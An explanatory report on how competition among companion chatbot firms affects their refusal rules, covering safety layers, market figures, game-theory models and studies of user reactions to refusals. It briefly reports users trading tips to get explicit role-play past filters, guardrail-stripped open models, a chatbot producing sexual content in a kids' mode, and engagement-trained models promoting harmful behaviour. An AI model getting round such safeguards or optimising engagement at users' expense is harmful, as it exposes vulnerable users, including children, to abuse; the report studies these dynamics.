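# Competition and refusal rules among companion chatbot firms

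## What is a refusal threshold, and what do companion chatbot firms sell?

A companion chatbot is a chatbot that a firm sells as a friend, partner or fictional character, for conversations meant to last days or months. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to write plausible continuations of the text before it. Users can usually choose the companion's looks, voice and temperament, and many grow attached to it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (2026) singles out children as especially vulnerable, citing reports of sexualised conversations and of prompts to self-harm or suicide.

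Role-play apps belong to the same trade. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores in late 2025 and tried out a sample of 30. On 16 of the 30, users can publish characters for everyone else to talk to, which makes the app something like a library of interactive fiction. Another 13 keep users to companions of their own or the firm's, often a single "girlfriend" or "boyfriend". (The last app barely worked.)

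A companion chatbot's refusal threshold is how severe a request must be before the chatbot declines it, steers away from it or filters the reply. Permissive products refuse fewer requests than strict ones, but even the most permissive tend to have some written rules. All the terms of service that Brigham and colleagues examined prohibited at least some harmful or illegal uses. Firms loosen and tighten their thresholds over time, sometimes without announcing it.

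### Where a request can stop

For example, a user might spend a week in a story with a ship's captain whose profile gives her age as 35. After the two kiss, the user writes that they go below to the cabin and asks what happens next. The message is not explicit, and the scene would fit in a paperback romance, but any of five layers of the product can still stop it.

An **age check** may keep this user out or limit them to a restricted version of the app. These checks are usually easy to pass. Of the 24 apps with an adult rating in Brigham and colleagues' sample, five never asked the user's age inside the app. Others asked for a birthday, a birth year or confirmation that the user was over 18. Character.AI and Jupi AI offered optional checks by outside companies, using a photo or face scan and an identity document. Some apps restrict users instead of excluding them. Talkie Lab's "Teenager Mode",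 for example, turns off image generation and stops users from searching for, creating or sharing characters. The captain's admirer most likely gets in by entering a date of birth.

**Rules on characters.** The captain also has to be a character the firm allows. Seewa AI, a one-man site described in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), lists all its characters as over 18. AICHIKI, which a couple runs from Romania, requires users to present any character they create as 16 or older. Such rules apply before a conversation starts, and removing a character prevents every conversation with it. They are also imprecise, because the age on a profile does not determine how the model will play the character.

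The **system prompt** is text the firm places before the conversation, hidden from the user, which the model processes along with each message. It might tell the model to keep romance tasteful and cut away before sex scenes. This is the easiest layer to change. By editing a paragraph, the firm can loosen the rules the same day, for all users or only for paying ones. However, the model can drift from these instructions during a long conversation.

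**Model training.** Developers train models to decline certain requests, and this tendency carries over to every app built on the model unless someone trains it out. A small firm that rents or downloads a model inherits this training, so its choice of model partly determines its refusal threshold. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that users could plug in their own models, including open-source ones stripped of their guardrails that would "pretty much say anything".

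An **output filter** is a second program that checks the reply, and often the user's message, then blocks the reply, replaces it or flags it for a person to review. Jupi AI's documentation describes filters that detect and block content about suicide. Flagging is weaker than blocking because the user may have read the reply before anyone reviews it. At AICHIKI, the founder, Rudolf Fancsiki, and his wife do this review.

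The threshold a user meets is the combined effect of all these layers. A single strict layer can block the cabin scene, so a firm that wants to allow it has to loosen every layer that would stop it. The layers are also inexact. Language models are partly random, so the same message can be allowed one day and refused the next. Brigham and colleagues cite a risk assessment in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexual and violent content after prolonged use with its "Kids mode" switched on. A written policy or a single test conversation is therefore poor evidence of where a threshold lies.

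### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining a request that carries no real risk. For example, an app might respond with a suicide hotline when a character says she could die of embarrassment, or a filter might delete a sword fight. In role-play, this does more than briefly annoy users, because it interrupts the story they came for.

Some over-refusal occurs because rule-breaking messages are rare, so even a filter that seldom errs can stop more acceptable messages than bad ones. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 messages on an app break its rules, and that its filter catches 95 of them but wrongly stops 2% of the rest, or 198 messages. About two thirds of the filter's 293 stops are then mistakes. The firm could loosen the filter until it wrongly stops only 50 messages, but it might then catch only 80 of the real breaches and miss 20 instead of five. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern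 holds for any imperfect filter used to detect something rare.) Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the firm would need a better filter to reduce both.

A user who asks for "fewer refusals" may want fewer mistaken refusals, or may want permission to do things the rules forbid on purpose. Competition that reduces mistaken refusals is ordinary product improvement. Competition becomes a safety problem when firms drop rules that were preventing harm, and outsiders may see little difference between the two changes.

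### Sex, self-harm and minors

A product has separate refusal thresholds for sexual content, self-harm and content involving minors, and a firm can loosen one while tightening another.

Sexual role-play between adults is lawful in many countries, and many customers will pay for it, so each refusal costs the firm money. The main risk is that the customer is a child, which is why this threshold depends heavily on the age check.

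Self-harm is different because a firm has no obvious premium tier to sell, and a flat refusal can be the wrong response. Someone who says they feel hopeless may need the chatbot to keep talking and direct them to help. A product can fail by encouraging the user to self-harm, by refusing to talk, or by failing to detect their distress. Brigham and colleagues sent their 30 apps the messages "im not feeling well today" and "im depressed" and saw no app-level response, such as a notice or a helpline. They deliberately sent nothing about suicide, so the test doesn't show how the apps would respond in a crisis. Seven of the apps directed users in crisis to helplines in their terms of service, which few people in distress will read.

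People tend to confuse two questions about minors: whether the user is a child and whether the character is. Sexual content depicting children is illegal in most countries, and some countries' laws also cover fictional characters. A mainstream firm has little to gain by allowing such content. But a firm could ban all child characters and still let a 14-year-old into an explicit chat with an adult character. AICHIKI raised its declared minimum age for users from 13 to 16 and later set the same minimum for characters.

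### What the firms sell

Companion chatbot firms get most of their money directly from users. They usually offer a free basic service and sell subscriptions, in-app currencies and other extras. Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 110 platforms in *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* and found that some, particularly the sexually explicit ones, sell subscriptions that unlock explicit content and unlimited messages. On those platforms, the refusal threshold depends on whether the user subscribes, so the chatbot will write an explicit scene for a subscriber that it would refuse to write for a free user.

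Small developers told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism how they charge. Seewa AI allows ten free messages a day and sells subscriptions at $12.49 and $24.99 a month. Users can design a custom character for free, but they reach a paywall when they click "create". If they stop chatting for several days, an automated email continues the last conversation. HereHaven doesn't limit messages but charges for longer replies, extra personas and parallel chats with the same character. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Linky AI took in $700,000 through the two app stores in one month, according to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*.

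Advertising seems to matter less, though the evidence is thin. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a rather promotional Chinese review of the overseas app market in July 2026, describes an app called Dootchi that shows advertisements in its free version and also sells tiered subscriptions. The review lists lightly restricted conversation among the app's main attractions and reports over four million downloads in three months.

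Companion firms also pay for computing on every message, because the model has to process the conversation so far and then generate the reply piece by piece on expensive chips. A social network can show one more post for almost nothing, but a second hour of chat costs a companion firm about as much as the first, and possibly more, because there is more history to process. Luong said the average OpenCharacter user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform and the top 1% spent three to four hours. Firms lose money on heavy users who never pay, which explains why Seewa AI's founder, Noé Campo, said that "the game is to restrict as much free usage as possible". When Campo spoke to the Bureau, the site had nearly 400 users and brought in roughly $100 a month, or about 25 cents a user.

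Large firms have this problem too. Character.AI led Qian and colleagues' survey in both revenue and traffic, but it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, telling the court that AI entertainment had "proven to be costly to develop and grow" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). The company also had large legal bills, but it said the business was unsustainable even without them (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). Strict refusal rules can drive away paying customers that firms this short of money badly need, and an automated filter adds the expense of running another program on each message.

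### How big the market is

The most widely quoted numbers come from Appfigures, a firm that tracks the app stores. By July 2025, users worldwide had downloaded companion apps 220 million times, including 60 million downloads in the first half of 2025, up 88% on a year earlier. Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends* (2026) still used these figures in November 2026. According to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track*, consumers had spent $221 million in the apps by July 2025, and the top tenth of apps took 89% of the revenue. That is about a dollar per download since the market began. For the first half of 2025 alone, Tremolada, in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*, gives revenue of $82 million and a projection of more than $120 million for the year. These counts exclude payments made on websites, which do not have to pass an app store's review.

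Estimates for the web are much larger and much less certain. Qian and colleagues put UK traffic between January and March 2025 at 46 to 91 million visits a month, and global traffic at 1.1 to 2.2 billion. Most of this is a guess at how much use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar assistants resembles companionship. The underlying studies support anything from 3.4% to 39.8% of conversations, depending partly on whether small talk counts. Qian and colleagues attribute between 805 million and 1.9 billion of the global visits to these assistants, which leaves about 300 million for dedicated companion platforms at either end of the range. For the UK, they give romantic and sexual sites 5.2 million visits a month and a 44% share. Those two figures are consistent only if the dedicated market is about 12 million visits a month, roughly a quarter of the low estimate for UK traffic.

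The UK revenue figure needs even more care. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported an estimate by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, that the country's companion sector generated about £1.3 billion in 2024 and would grow by 32% a year for four years. Qian and colleagues' estimates imply annual revenue of about $1.1 billion for dedicated platforms worldwide, though they had to assume most firms' revenue. The British figure must either cover much more than companion apps or be too large.

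Later user counts suggest that the audience is large and still growing. Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (December 2025) reports that English-language companion apps have 68 million monthly users and 16 million daily users. The Chinese review of July 2026 puts Talkie alone above 30 million monthly users, and companion and character apps make up more than half of its list of the fastest-growing AI apps. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or someone to talk to, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*.

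### Race or division

Competition for these users may lead firms to loosen their rules. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that a company that builds a safer, less addictive product loses users to competitors that do not. If so, the likely result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm loosens its rules because rivals do or might, and the outcome is worse than if all had held firm. Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented a bereaved mother in her case against Character.AI, used that phrase for the small firms now collecting Character.AI's former users. The other possibility is segmentation, in which firms settle at different levels of strictness and serve different people, much as a family cinema survives in a town that also has an adult one. Permissive apps exist under both accounts, so finding some does little to show which is right. Better evidence would be whether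 strict firms can keep their business without loosening their rules, which they can do in a segmented market but not in a race to the bottom.

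## Under what conditions does competition loosen safety rules?

Loosening a refusal threshold can win a firm users but can also lead to lawsuits against it. Whether loosening is profitable depends on the size of each effect and on what rivals do. A small game with invented numbers shows how these factors interact.

### Two apps and 100 users

Suppose two companion apps, A and B, compete for 100 users, each worth $10 a month. Each app chooses strict or permissive refusal rules. If they make the same choice, they get 50 users each. If only one is permissive, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. A strict app expects harm to cost it $1 per user per month in lawsuits, fines and lost business partners, which leaves it $9 per user. A permissive app expects harm to cost it L dollars per user per month. The tables give monthly profits in dollars, with App A's first.

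**L = $3**

| | B strict | B permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 450, 450 | 270, 490 |
| **A permissive** | 490, 270 | 350, 350 |

When both apps are strict, each earns 50 users × $9 = $450. App A can raise this to 70 × $7 = $490 by loosening its rules. That leaves App B with 30 users and $270, which it can raise to $350 by loosening too. Both now earn $100 less than at the start, but an app that tightened alone would drop to $270. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a race to the bottom.

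**L = $4**

| | B strict | B permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 450, 450 | 270, 420 |
| **A permissive** | 420, 270 | 300, 300 |

Loosening first no longer pays, because the app that does so would earn $420 instead of $450. But two apps that are already permissive will stay that way, since tightening alone would cut an app's profit from $300 to $270. Both outcomes are stable, and which one occurs depends on the market's history and what the firms expect of each other.

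**L = $5**

| | B strict | B permissive |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | 450, 450 | 270, 350 |
| **A permissive** | 350, 270 | 250, 250 |

Now strictness always pays. It earns $450 instead of $350 against a strict rival, and $270 instead of $250 against a permissive one.

Two inequalities give the cut-offs between these cases. An app gains by loosening first if 70 × (10 − L) is more than 450, which is true when L is below about $3.57. It gains by following a permissive rival if 50 × (10 − L) is more than 270, which is true when L is below $4.60.

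Both cut-offs depend heavily on how many users care about refusal rules. If a lone permissive app wins a share s of the users, the cut-offs are 10 − 9/(2s) and 10 − 18(1 − s). At s = 0.9 they rise to $5 and $8.20, so the race would continue even under much larger penalties. At s = 0.5, where users ignore refusal rules, both fall to $1, and an app loosens its rules only if being permissive is cheaper.

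In the tables, each firm also chooses only once, whereas real firms can respond to each other. At L = $3, App A gains $40 a month until App B notices and follows, and loses $100 a month after that. If B would follow quickly, A does better to keep its rules strict. Companion firms have less reason to do this, because they can loosen their rules quietly by editing a system prompt, and because a firm close to bankruptcy may need this month's $40 more than next year's $1,200.

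### Different tastes

The basic game can't produce segmentation, where the apps settle at different levels. That would require L to be both below $3.57 for the permissive app and above $4.60 for the strict one. Changing s moves these cut-offs but never reverses their order.

The market can segment if apps can charge more by being different. If an app with no close substitute can charge $14 instead of $10, then at L = $3 the permissive app earns 70 × $11 = $770 and the strict one earns 30 × $13 = $390. The strict app would earn more if both were strict ($450), but it stays strict because loosening would now bring it only $350.

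Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Market Games for Generative Models*, worked out when platforms choosing from the same pool of AI models will pick different ones. Each type of user goes to the platform whose model they rate highest. In one example, half the users rate model 1 at 0.90 and model 2 at 0.85, while the other half rate them at 0.35 and 0.80. Model 2 is better on average, but two platforms choose different models because half the users prefer model 1. When both groups prefer model 2, both platforms choose it.

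A large enough majority can also lead every platform to choose the same model. The size needed depends on how strongly the majority prefers its favourite, compared with how much the models differ for everyone else. If the two are equal, a two-thirds majority is enough. Companion apps could therefore all adopt a strict rule or a permissive one, depending on what most users want. Wei and colleagues leave out prices and harm, and their scores measure only what users like.

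Some users of general assistants do seem to want fewer restrictions. In the *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) survey, content filtering was the second most common frustration, at 15.3%, and freedom from censorship mattered more to Grok's users than to any other platform's. But their satisfaction with Grok was only middling, so permissiveness doesn't make up for a weaker product.

In theory, competition can loosen safety rules. *Content Moderation and the Formation of Online Communities* (2023) models new platforms that challenge an established one in a "market for rules", as Parler and Mastodon challenged Twitter. In the model, a platform that is worse at matching content to users can still win if they prefer its moderation rules, even when its rival already has a community. A small companion firm with a weaker language model might likewise compete by offering rules that users prefer.

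### Attached users

Someone who has talked to the same character for a year can't easily move that character to another app. In the game, this attachment would reduce the number of users who switch. If a lone permissive app wins 60 users instead of 70, the cut-offs fall to $2.50 and $2.80, and strictness is always more profitable at L = $3, the value that previously produced a race.

Companion chatbots often make it harder for users to leave. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that said they needed them, and one woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that this exploits people's urge to look after others as well as their own need for closeness, so that quitting feels like abandoning someone. If these feelings keep users from switching to a rival,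 a firm has less need to match that rival's looser rules, but the design that keeps them may itself be harmful.

Users' attachment to their chatbot characters probably restrains competition for existing users more than competition for new ones, so its effect is easy to overestimate. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes apps that have sessions as long as those of games but lose many users over time. Firms with that much turnover must keep recruiting, and new users have no character to lose by choosing a rival.

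### A rival that cannot pay

So far both apps have faced the same L. Suppose instead that a permissive app causes $5 of harm per user, and that an established firm would have to pay for all of it. A new firm with almost no assets is judgment-proof and expects to pay only $1 per user. The new firm will always be permissive, and earns 70 × $9 = $630 against a strict rival. The established firm stays strict, because loosening would cut its profit from $270 to $250.

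Although this looks like segmentation from outside, 70 of the 100 users are now on an app whose owner pays for a fifth of the harm, and the app might not survive if it had to pay for the rest. If the established firm's own L were $4, the newcomer's entry would lead it to loosen its rules too, since doing so would raise its profit from $270 to $300, whereas two established firms facing $4 could both have stayed strict.

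*Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models a similar advantage for newcomers. An established company and a new one each choose how to split their training data between performance and safety. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it must meet a tighter safety limit, which lowers its performance. The new company can therefore match it with less data. Even if the established company has unlimited data, the newcomer needs only a finite amount, provided its safety limit is looser.

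Jagadeesan and colleagues treat the safety limits as given, so their model doesn't show whether the established company would respond by loosening its own. For companion startups, data is also a smaller obstacle than they assume, because a startup can rent or download a finished model.

### Harm to other people

L is what the firm pays, which may be far less than the harm done. When the harm falls on outsiders, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has turned into a sexual character, users have no selfish reason to leave.

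The best evidence on this kind of competition comes from vehicle emissions testing in New York State, which licenses private garages to do the tests. Drivers want to pass, garages want their repair business, and the exhaust harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a higher share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, was associated with more leniency.

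Two other findings match the game. When facing competition, new garages were more lenient than established ones, and garages loosened less when their customers were less likely to leave. Bennett and colleagues also checked the effect of competition using a change in testing technology. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test that mechanics could easily rig, while newer cars were tested by computer. Competition increased leniency most where cheating was easiest, which is hard to explain by differences between neighbourhoods.

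The comparison with companion apps is imperfect. Test prices were fixed, so leniency was one of the few ways a garage could compete, whereas companion firms can also compete on price, characters and writing quality. On the other hand, the garages were breaking the law, while much of what a permissive companion app offers is legal, so leniency carries less legal risk for companion firms.

### Harm that users misjudge

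Users may also choose a product that is bad for them without realising it. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models an established social media platform and a slightly worse newcomer. Each decides how much harmful but engaging content to show. "Rational" users take the harm into account when choosing a platform, and "naive" users ignore it.

If most users are naive, the established platform shows as much harmful content as possible. Rational users move to the newcomer. Because their only alternative is so bad, the newcomer adds harmful content until they are barely better off than with no platform at all. With users split between the two platforms, everyone is worse off than if they had all stayed on one moderately careful platform.

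The effect of competition in this model therefore depends on how many users are rational and how strong the established platform is. When few users are rational, competition leaves people no better off than a monopoly would. When many are rational and the established platform is strong, competition helps people. Between these cases it harms them, because keeping the rational users would require more restraint than under monopoly, and the established platform stops trying to keep most of them.

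Banchio and colleagues assume that revenue rises with the time users spend. This assumption only partly fits companion apps, because heavy users who never pay cost the firm money. It fits better where the firm sells extra messages or where long conversations lead to subscriptions.

Users' demand for such products may also have limits. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose whether to keep their chatbot without knowing which model it was. They showed no demand for a model that was more sycophantic, or more inclined to take their side, than the baseline. This suggests that competition to please users could stop short of extreme sycophancy, though it doesn't show that participants dislike sycophancy, because the baseline may already have been tuned to their taste.

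A more hopeful theory is that firms' biases can cancel out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults models from several drug companies, each of which favours its own drug. The doctor can do as well as they would with one unbiased model if some weighted mix of the companies' aims comes close to their own. Companion firms are unlikely to meet this condition, since they all profit when users keep using their products and paying for them.

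### Subscribers and advertisers

Economists have studied moderation mainly on social media, where the results depend on the platform's source of revenue. *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) models a platform with no competitor. Its users range from 0 to 1 in how extreme their posts are. They enjoy posting, and more extreme users enjoy it more. They also enjoy reading, but dislike posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cut-off and deletes all posts more extreme than that.

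A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible. Deleting extreme posts drives away the people who wrote them but attracts milder users, so it is worthwhile only if people care enough about reading compared with posting. A subscription platform moderates in fewer circumstances, because its fee has already put off many of the mild users, but it deletes more posts when it does moderate. If v is the most pleasure a user can get from reading, the advertising platform deletes posts more extreme than √(2v), and the subscription platform deletes posts more extreme than √(2v/3). At v = 0.3, these cut-offs are about 0.77 and 0.45.

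We should therefore expect subscription platforms to moderate either very strictly or not at all. Liu and colleagues checked this prediction against 103 social media sites. The only two without moderation relied mainly on subscriptions, while the subscription sites as a whole had more restrictive policies than the advertising ones. They call this evidence inconclusive, and two sites are a very small sample.

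Most companion firms sell subscriptions, but the model's reason for moderating barely applies to private chats, which no other user reads. Users care almost entirely about their own conversations, in which case the platform in the model doesn't moderate. Public libraries of user-made characters are closer to social media, and a firm may have good commercial reasons to moderate those but not the chats.

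Advertisers also affect how strictly a platform moderates. Madio and Quinn, in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, study a platform that is free to users and charges advertisers, who fear appearing next to unsafe content. Stricter moderation reassures advertisers but shrinks their audience by driving away any users who like that content. The platform doesn't moderate at all if users like unsafe content enough and advertisers lose little by being near it.

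When a second platform is added to the model, each user joins only one, while advertisers can use both. Competition is fiercer when users can switch more easily. If users like unsafe content, fiercer competition always loosens moderation. It can also loosen moderation when users mildly dislike unsafe content, because a cleaner platform attracts more advertisements, which users also dislike. Moderation tightens only if users' dislike of unsafe content exceeds half the product of the advertisers' reputational loss and the annoyance each advertisement causes.

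Companion firms funded by subscriptions face no pressure from advertisers, although an app store or card network can exert similar pressure by threatening to drop them. An app that starts showing advertisements, as Dootchi has, gains a reason to tighten its safety rules. But Madio and Quinn's result suggests that this reason weakens when users can easily move to an app with looser ones.

### When competition makes products safer

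*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favourable result for a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms. The firms pay for any accidents the model causes, such as toxic replies or bad advice, and both they and the supplier can reduce accidents by collecting more safety data. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its competitors, so competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. For two firms selling close substitutes, Tsoy's formulas give about 29% more investment than that level under plausible values.

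Users want different things here than in the race. Tsoy's customers don't seek out accidents, and safety training doesn't make the product less useful to them. This is the version of the game in which users ignore refusal rules and both cut-offs fall to $1. It applies to a companion that turns abusive unprompted, or a filter that mistakes a sword fight for a threat, because a firm can win customers by fixing either problem. It doesn't apply to an explicit scene that the user requested.

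Even in this model, competition reduces the firms' profits and can leave less money for safety overall. The supplier may also invest too little because its customers don't pay it for the full benefit. Minimum standards raise investment in the model, though very strict ones can drive firms out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak standards can make products less safe, but that suitable standards for both the supplier and the firm using its AI model can improve both safety and performance. Firms might welcome such a rule, since in the game a ban on permissive apps would raise each firm's profit from $350 to $450 at L = $3.

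Firms can also loosen their products without deciding to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with a 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The effects may not be the same size with real users. But a companion firm that trains its chatbot to maximise engagement could loosen the product without changing its written rules.

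### Telling a race from segmentation

The most useful evidence is how firms and users respond to change.

| Observation | Race to the bottom | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| A rival loosens | Strict firms lose users and follow | Strict firms keep most of their revenue and their rules |
| A firm tightens alone | It loses revenue and later loosens again | It loses some users but attracts others who prefer a strict app |
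| New firms enter | Existing firms loosen, especially those whose users can easily leave | Newcomers open at several levels, some of them strict |
| Range of thresholds over time | The strictest products disappear | The range stays wide |
| A proposal to bind every firm to strict rules | Most firms would gain from it | Permissive firms would lose from it |

The garages resembled the race on the fourth point, because competition reduced the number that tested strictly. A firm can easily fake the last point by publicly praising a common rule that it expects to fail. Its lobbying and its own product are better evidence than its statements.

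Many apps may loosen their rules in the same month because a popular open model with fewer built-in refusals has come out, not because they are reacting to each other. Comparing rules on different kinds of content helps identify the cause. Competition should loosen the rules on sexual role-play far more than those on self-harm, because customers pay for sexual role-play. If both loosen together, a change of model or a cut in moderation spending is a more likely cause.

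Even if firms keep different refusal thresholds over time, the market may not be working well. The strict firm facing a judgment-proof rival also kept its rules and its remaining users. To rule that case out, an investigator would need to know whether the permissive apps could still make money if they paid for the harm they caused.

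## Do users choose chatbots that refuse less?

There is good evidence that users dislike refusals, weaker evidence that they leave for chatbots that refuse less, and very little evidence on how much more they would pay for one. Only leaving and paying more affect a firm's income.

### Votes against refusals

The most direct evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two AI models, and vote for the better reply or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single prompt.

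Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which then sorted the full set. The classifier was right on 88% of the labelled replies held back for testing. In an **ethical refusal**, the model declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, such as a question about how to hack a computer. In a **technical refusal**, it declines because it lacks the information or ability, for example to give today's gold price. In a **disclaimer**, it raises the same kinds of concern but still answers.

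| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Contests won | Won against a normal reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87% | 36% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Even normal replies won only 36% of the time, because nearly a third of their comparisons were ties. After adjusting for the models and for the replies' length and relevance, Pasch found that an ethical refusal cut the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21.

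Some of this is unsurprising, since people usually prefer a reply that gives them what they asked for. But technical refusals also leave the user with nothing, and they won twice as often as ethical ones. Pasch suggests that an ethical refusal can feel like a judgement of the user. The quality of the competing reply may matter too, since some voters will notice when a model without access to live data makes up today's gold price.

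Voters were slightly more forgiving when there was a clear reason to refuse, but even those refusals rarely won. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that drew ethical refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of contests, while refusals of the other prompts, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, won 7%.

These votes are weak evidence about sexual role-play. Only 42 of the ethical refusals were to sexual prompts, and about two of those won their contests. Arena's visitors are also volunteers comparing models, and few are likely to be in the middle of a long story with a character they know.

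Users' reactions depend partly on how a chatbot refuses. Pasch found that longer ethical refusals won more often. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with 480 participants, flat refusals produced the worst reactions. Partial compliance, where the chatbot helps with some of the request, produced reactions closest to those for a full answer. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's intent explained almost none.

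*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that participants were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations, which are false answers presented as true. When refusals were rare, adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. These refusals resemble Pasch's technical ones, so the result may not apply to safety refusals. But a firm can probably make its refusals less annoying without loosening its refusal rules. A role-play app can decline within the story, for example by having a ship's captain close the cabin door and then skipping to the next morning.

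### What users do after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, comes closest to replicating Pasch's result with users' behaviour instead of their votes. The study uses the randomness in models' refusals. In one case, two people sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent gangster's speech. The model refused one person, who left, and wrote the speech for the other, who kept chatting.

Kireyev used logs from 15 models to compare users who had sent similar prompts, and recorded whether each sent another message after the first reply. Thirteen samples, each covering one model and one set of conversations, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

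A simple comparison would overstate how much refusals drive users away, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not the model refuses. With the model Koala-13b, users who met a refusal were 21 percentage points less likely to continue than other users. When Kireyev accounted for what users had asked, the gap shrank to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

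Some users respond to a refusal by trying harder. In the sample for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes Character.AI users swapping tips on Reddit for getting explicit role-play past the filters. A firm with strict rules may therefore keep many frustrated users, at least for a while, because they think they can get around them.

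Kireyev's measure covers only the next message, so it can't show whether someone who left came back the following day or cancelled an account. The logs also come from research-related sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against assuming the effects would be the same size in consumer products.

### How much role-play there is

Two published figures for role-play's share of AI use differ more than 100-fold. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of AI models, and found that role-play made up about 52% of its traffic to open models, which anyone can download. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

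The two samples differ in almost every respect. HBS AI Institute describes how the ChatGPT researchers drew theirs.

| | OpenRouter | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Developers and individuals who choose among 300 or more models | Users of one general assistant |
| Unit | Tokens (pieces of words) processed by open models | Messages |
| Sample | About 0.25% of prompts, from customers who shared data for a discount | About 1.1 million conversations |
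| Period | From May 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 |
| Category | Role-playing games, adult content and some creative dialogue | Games and role-play |

Token counts give more weight to long conversations, because an app usually resends the earlier conversation with each new message. If a message and its reply take up 200 tokens, 100 unrelated questions would use 20,000 tokens. A story with 100 exchanges would use about a million if the app resent all of it each time. A fairly small number of devoted role-players could therefore produce a large share of the tokens.

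The 52% also covers only open models, which handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so role-play on open models was about a sixth of all traffic. Across all models, programming accounted for more traffic than role-play.

Role-play's 0.4% share of ChatGPT messages still comes to about 10 million messages a day, because users send 2.5 billion in total. The share also depends on which categories are counted. Relationships and personal reflection made up another 1.9% of messages, while OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 11% of use as "expressing", which includes personal reflection, exploration and play.

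People also sort themselves between the two services. Someone who wants explicit role-play has good reason to leave an assistant that refuses it and try a service that offers hundreds of models. Neither figure measures the share of people who want a companion chatbot, let alone a permissive one. A strict app would allow much role-play, such as dragon hunts and detective stories.

### Moving to a looser product

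Role-play on OpenRouter moved towards open models in 2025. The share of role-play tokens handled by closed models, which their makers don't release for download, fell from about 70% in May to 42% by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open models partly to their lighter content filters. However, open models also tend to be cheaper, and they improved quickly that year. OpenRouter's customers can choose a different model for each request, so switching is much easier for them than for someone who has had the same companion for a year. A single large app changing its model could also shift the totals.

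*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) used Arena votes to estimate which models people would choose, given the quality of the replies and the chance of a refusal. Closed models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but refused more. Their refusals allowed weaker open models to compete for users with risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same rules, the closed models could gain more of the market.

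That looks like segmentation, but these market shares are estimated from votes rather than observed switching, because Arena visitors don't pay for a model or give up the one they were using.

Users of companion chatbots do talk about switching. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that people angry about filters often recommended platforms with looser moderation. The Character.AI users in *Caught in a Mafia Romance* complained far more often about too little sexual behaviour than about too much. However, Reddit posts overrepresent people with grievances, and recommending another app is easier than leaving a companion. Both studies also found that some users disliked characters that made unprompted sexual advances.

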